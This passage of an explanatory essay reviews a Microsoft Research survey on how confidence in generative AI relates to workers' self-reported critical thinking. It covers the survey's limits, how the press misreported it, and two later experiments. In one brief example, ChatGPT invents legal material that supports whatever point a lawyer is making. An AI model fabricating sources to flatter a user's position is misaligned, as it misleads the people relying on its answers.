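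Their third proposal is to combine reports from many products so that policymakers can see which risks recur and where standards fall short. This is promising because the reports would all use the same 12 categories and would record problems before anyone was harmed, whereas the incident database behind Lee's taxonomy includes only those that reach the press. But if many teams used the same model, a risk might appear often in the reports partly because that model tends to suggest it. Companies would also have to be willing to share their reports. One participant in the evaluation doubted that the reports would even reach a company's own leadership, because developers would not want to get in trouble for risks they had missed.

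## The Microsoft Research survey on AI and critical thinking

Before Privy, Lee studied how much people think for themselves when AI can do the work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, about using generative AI at work. The more confident people were that AI could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. News outlets took this as evidence that AI damages the mind, but the survey could not show that.

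Lee, affiliated with Carnegie Mellon, is the first author, and the other six authors worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. The paper includes thanks to two Microsoft groups for their guidance but doesn't mention Lee's internship or list each author's contributions. Lee's position as first author suggests that he led the project.

### How the survey worked

The team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to speak fluent English and use generative AI at work at least once a week. The team received 333 responses and excluded 14 whose written answers showed little effort. The remaining 319 participants spent 43 minutes on the survey on average and received £10 each. Nearly all of them (97%) used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

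Each participant described three real tasks they had done with AI. Where possible, one involved creating something, one involved finding or working with information, and one involved getting advice. The team collected 957 examples and kept 936 after removing those that were vague, duplicated or not about generative AI. The examples cover far more kinds of work than a laboratory experiment could, but nobody could check what had happened in them.

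The team defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals well known in education. Its six activities are recalling facts (knowledge), organising and summarising ideas (comprehension), using knowledge to solve new problems (application), breaking a problem down (analysis), combining ideas (synthesis) and judging quality (evaluation). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions exist, and chose this one partly because it is simple enough for a survey. It is also very broad. It includes remembering facts, which few people would call critical thinking, so it isn't obviously a loss if AI makes that easier.

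For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they had done any "reflective/critical thinking". Even a small correction could count, such as one teacher's example of noticing that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers and changing the prompt. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether each of the six activities took more or less effort than it would have without AI.

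They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in their own ability to do the task without AI, in AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate AI's output. At the end, they also answered questions about how much they reflected on their work in general and how much they trusted generative AI overall.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. To see what predicted a "yes", the team used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" differ with each factor when the others stay the same. The odds are the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". Because most people contributed several examples, the model also gave each participant a personal baseline. In simplified form:

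log(odds of "yes") = personal baseline − 0.69 × confidence in AI + 0.26 × confidence in self + 0.31 × confidence in evaluating + 0.52 × tendency to reflect + other factors

The coefficient of −0.69 means that each extra point of confidence in AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of self-confidence, about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating AI's output, and about 68% higher for each extra standard deviation in the tendency to reflect.

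Of the three confidence measures, confidence in AI had the strongest statistical evidence (p < 0.001, compared with 0.026 for self-confidence and 0.046 for confidence in evaluating). The type of task, the participant's age and gender, and the occupation's risk of automation showed no clear relationship with critical thinking. Neither did general trust in AI, perhaps because confidence on the particular task already captured it.

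The model's coefficient does not separate two possible explanations. A person may think less about the tasks for which they trust AI, or people who trust AI may think less about all their tasks. The difference matters to an employer because a warning attached to particular tasks might help in the first case, while training particular people would make more sense in the second.

### What prompted or prevented it

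The most common reason participants gave for thinking critically was to avoid a bad outcome, which 116 of them mentioned. A pharmacist double-checked a professional development record because a mistake could lead to suspension. Another participant, whose supervisor was younger and from a different culture, considered age and hierarchy before sending emails that ChatGPT had helped write. Seventy-four people wanted to improve the quality of their work, but only 13 mentioned developing their skills.

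The most common obstacle to critical thinking was trust in and reliance on AI, which 83 people described. Fifty-five considered the task trivial, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time. Among those who wanted to do better, 58 had trouble judging AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 72 had trouble improving them.

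Some of these decisions were sensible. One participant did not check AI-written marketing copy because another part of the team would verify and rewrite it. But Lee and colleagues worry that people who save their critical thinking for important tasks may be out of practice when one arrives. The survey did not test this argument, which comes from earlier research, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

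### Three shifts in the work

In most examples, participants said AI reduced the effort of all six activities. The last column of the table shows how the effort rating, coded from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), changed with each extra point of confidence in AI.

| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort | Change per point of confidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 24% | 4% | −0.11 |
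| Comprehension | 79% | 16% | 5% | −0.13 |
| Application | 69% | 26% | 5% | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Analysis | 72% | 24% | 4% | −0.15 |
| Synthesis | 76% | 19% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% | −0.23 |

From participants' written explanations, Lee and colleagues concluded that AI also changes what the effort goes into. They describe three shifts:

- **From gathering information to verifying it.** A lawyer used ChatGPT to find laws relevant to a case, but it tended to invent material that supported whatever point he was making. He then had to spend time checking it.
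- **From solving problems to integrating responses.** One participant had to edit an AI-written blog post heavily to fit the company's guidelines and tone. Another found that fitting generated code into existing code took more effort than writing it from scratch.
- **From doing the task to overseeing it.** The authors call this "stewardship", because the person remains responsible for the result. One participant who was learning a subject with Copilot had to keep bringing it back on course, as small inconsistencies grew during the conversation.

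The ratings point to a large net reduction in effort, though the word "shift" could suggest that the new work roughly replaces the old. The three shifts are better evidence of the kind of work that remains than of its amount. Even for evaluation, examples involving less effort outnumbered those involving more by over three to one. In the written answers, 111 people described getting information more easily and 56 described having to verify it.

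Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), a summary for a general audience, goes further by reporting that people put *more* effort into critical thinking with AI than without it when the stakes are high. Participants did describe checking important work carefully, but the questionnaire did not include a rating of each task's stakes, so the regressions could not test this claim.

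### Recommendations

Lee and colleagues organise their design advice around awareness, motivation and ability, the same three barriers that structured Lee's interviews about privacy. To raise awareness, an AI tool could interrupt users when they are likely to overlook a need for critical thinking, or offer help when they ask. To raise motivation, it could present critical thinking as a way to develop professionally rather than an extra chore. To improve ability, it could explain its reasoning, guide users through a critique or help them compare claims with authoritative sources.

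Lee and colleagues also suggest giving users feedback on when AI's output is reliable and control over how much of a task it does. They recommend training workers to verify AI's output, integrate it into their work and oversee the task, along with practice at gathering information and solving problems so that those skills don't fade.

The survey did not test any of this advice, but Lee and colleagues cite a relevant study by Buçinca and colleagues. People in that study accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they had to wait for the AI's output or interact with it. Those measures worked better than simple explanations, so there is more support for interrupting users than for just showing them the model's reasoning.

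Microsoft Research also describes a 21-person study comparing two AI tools for investment decisions. One gave recommendations, while the other prompted people to explain their reasoning first and then gave feedback on it. The second tool encouraged deeper reflection, but some users found its feedback too general, and it risked reinforcing their existing biases.

Neither approach gives anyone more time. The sales representative with a daily quota would probably dismiss a prompt to reflect, however well designed. Changing the quota would help people in that position more than changing the software.

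### Why the survey cannot show a loss of skill

Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in AI may lead people to think less, but people who examine answers closely may also be more likely to find mistakes and lose confidence in AI. The order of the questionnaire makes the cause harder to identify, because people rated their confidence after saying whether they had thought critically. Someone who had just admitted to not checking an answer might rate AI highly to justify that decision.

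The difficulty of the task could also explain part of the result. People can reasonably be confident that AI will correct the grammar in a short email, and that task needs little critical thought anyway. The statistical model adjusted for the broad type of task but not for how hard or important it was. Self-confidence is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect expertise or just a high opinion of oneself.

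The measure of critical thinking is weaker still. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort at thinking critically, especially when they were happy with AI's answer. Less effort could also mean that AI had helped someone think just as well with less strain. Even an accurate self-report would only describe how someone handled one task, so it couldn't show whether they had become worse at thinking. To find that out, the team would have needed to test people's skills at least twice or compare similar people who did and didn't use AI.

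The survey is more useful as an account of when people decide not to check AI output. The obstacles respondents described are specific and often unflattering, and many, such as a quota or a lack of expertise, would exist whichever way the causation runs. The relationship with confidence in AI is also strong enough to justify an experiment. Researchers could tell some workers how often AI gets a type of task wrong, then plant errors in its output and count how many each group caught.

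### The headlines and Lee's response

404 Media's headline, *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, takes its quoted words from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues were paraphrasing Bainbridge's argument about automation, not reporting a result. 404 Media also reported that people think less critically the more they use AI at work, but the paper's analysis did not compare heavy users with light ones.

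Berger's (2025) Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains*, uses the same phrase in its headline, but its text correctly describes the confidence results as associations. It also quotes Tankelevitch, one of the Microsoft authors, who said more cautiously that people may review AI's output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes.

Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns* describes a "stark decrease" in scrutiny and says that people used no critical thinking in 40% of their tasks. That percentage matches the share of "no" answers in the survey. But the researchers had no figure for the same tasks without AI, so they could not have found a decrease in how often people thought critically.

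Other coverage was more careful. GC News' *Is artificial intelligence making us stupider?* noted that the study was about how users perceive AI's effect. TechRadar's *Shut it all down?* pointed out that only tests of ability, with a comparison group that never used AI for work, could show a real change.

The paper's wording made the misreadings easier. Its title refers to AI's "impact", and Lee and his co-authors wrote in the discussion that confidence "significantly influences" how people use AI tools. They described the limitations clearly, but later in the paper.

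Lee responded on Bluesky on 9 February 2025, saying he was thrilled to see the paper go viral and grateful for the "thoughtful critiques". He did not say which critiques he meant or answer any of them. In the same post, he quoted another user's claim that the research confirmed that relying on AI erodes critical thinking, and did not correct it. He posted about the paper again on 28 March, asking how AI tools "reshape" critical thinking, which is closer to what the survey examined.

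### Two later experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) cites Lee's survey as an example of largely correlational evidence. For the paper, Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, already had the correct answers. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The table shows how people did on those three.

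| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but members of the AI group could pass that check with the assistant's help. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by first giving everyone a short test without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

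Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that AI caused the lower scores, but not that it damaged anyone's ability. The control group had just practised on similar problems, while many people in the AI group had asked for the answers, so missed practice could explain much of the gap. The test also came immediately after the assistant was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

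The experiments measured how well people worked after losing AI rather than how critically they thought while using it, so they did not replicate Lee's survey. The assistant had the right answers, so people would have gained little by scrutinising them. Participants were also solving set problems for a fixed payment, without the professional consequences that led the pharmacist to double-check.

In the second study, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan had 45 minutes to recommend ways for the university's shop to reach more alumni. Some classes could use ChatGPT, some received short training in causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither. The training taught students to set out chains of cause and effect, explain why each link should hold and say when it might not.

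Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1 in the group that had neither ChatGPT nor the training. The training did not improve grades, but it led students to explain their reasoning more fully and propose more varied ideas, whether or not they had ChatGPT.

This is encouraging, and it fits the survey's finding that people who tend to reflect on their work were more likely to report thinking critically with AI. But the researchers had asked the trained students to apply what they had just learned, so the trial doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, or a month later. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each condition, and with only 13 classes, differences between the classes could have affected the results.

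During the project, four of the twelve authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments" because they still had to evaluate the responses and choose what to include. Asirvatham and colleagues were more cautious in the paper. They did not trace how students reached their answers, and could not say whether the students had learned anything or just obtained better text.

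The trial does not replicate the survey, because the Bocconi researchers assessed finished documents, whereas Lee and colleagues asked people about their thinking, which a document does not always show. Someone who submits AI's answer unchanged may have considered it carefully or not read it at all. Bocconi University quotes Alfonso Gambardella, a co-author of the trial, as calling it "just one piece of a mosaic" that needs many more studies.
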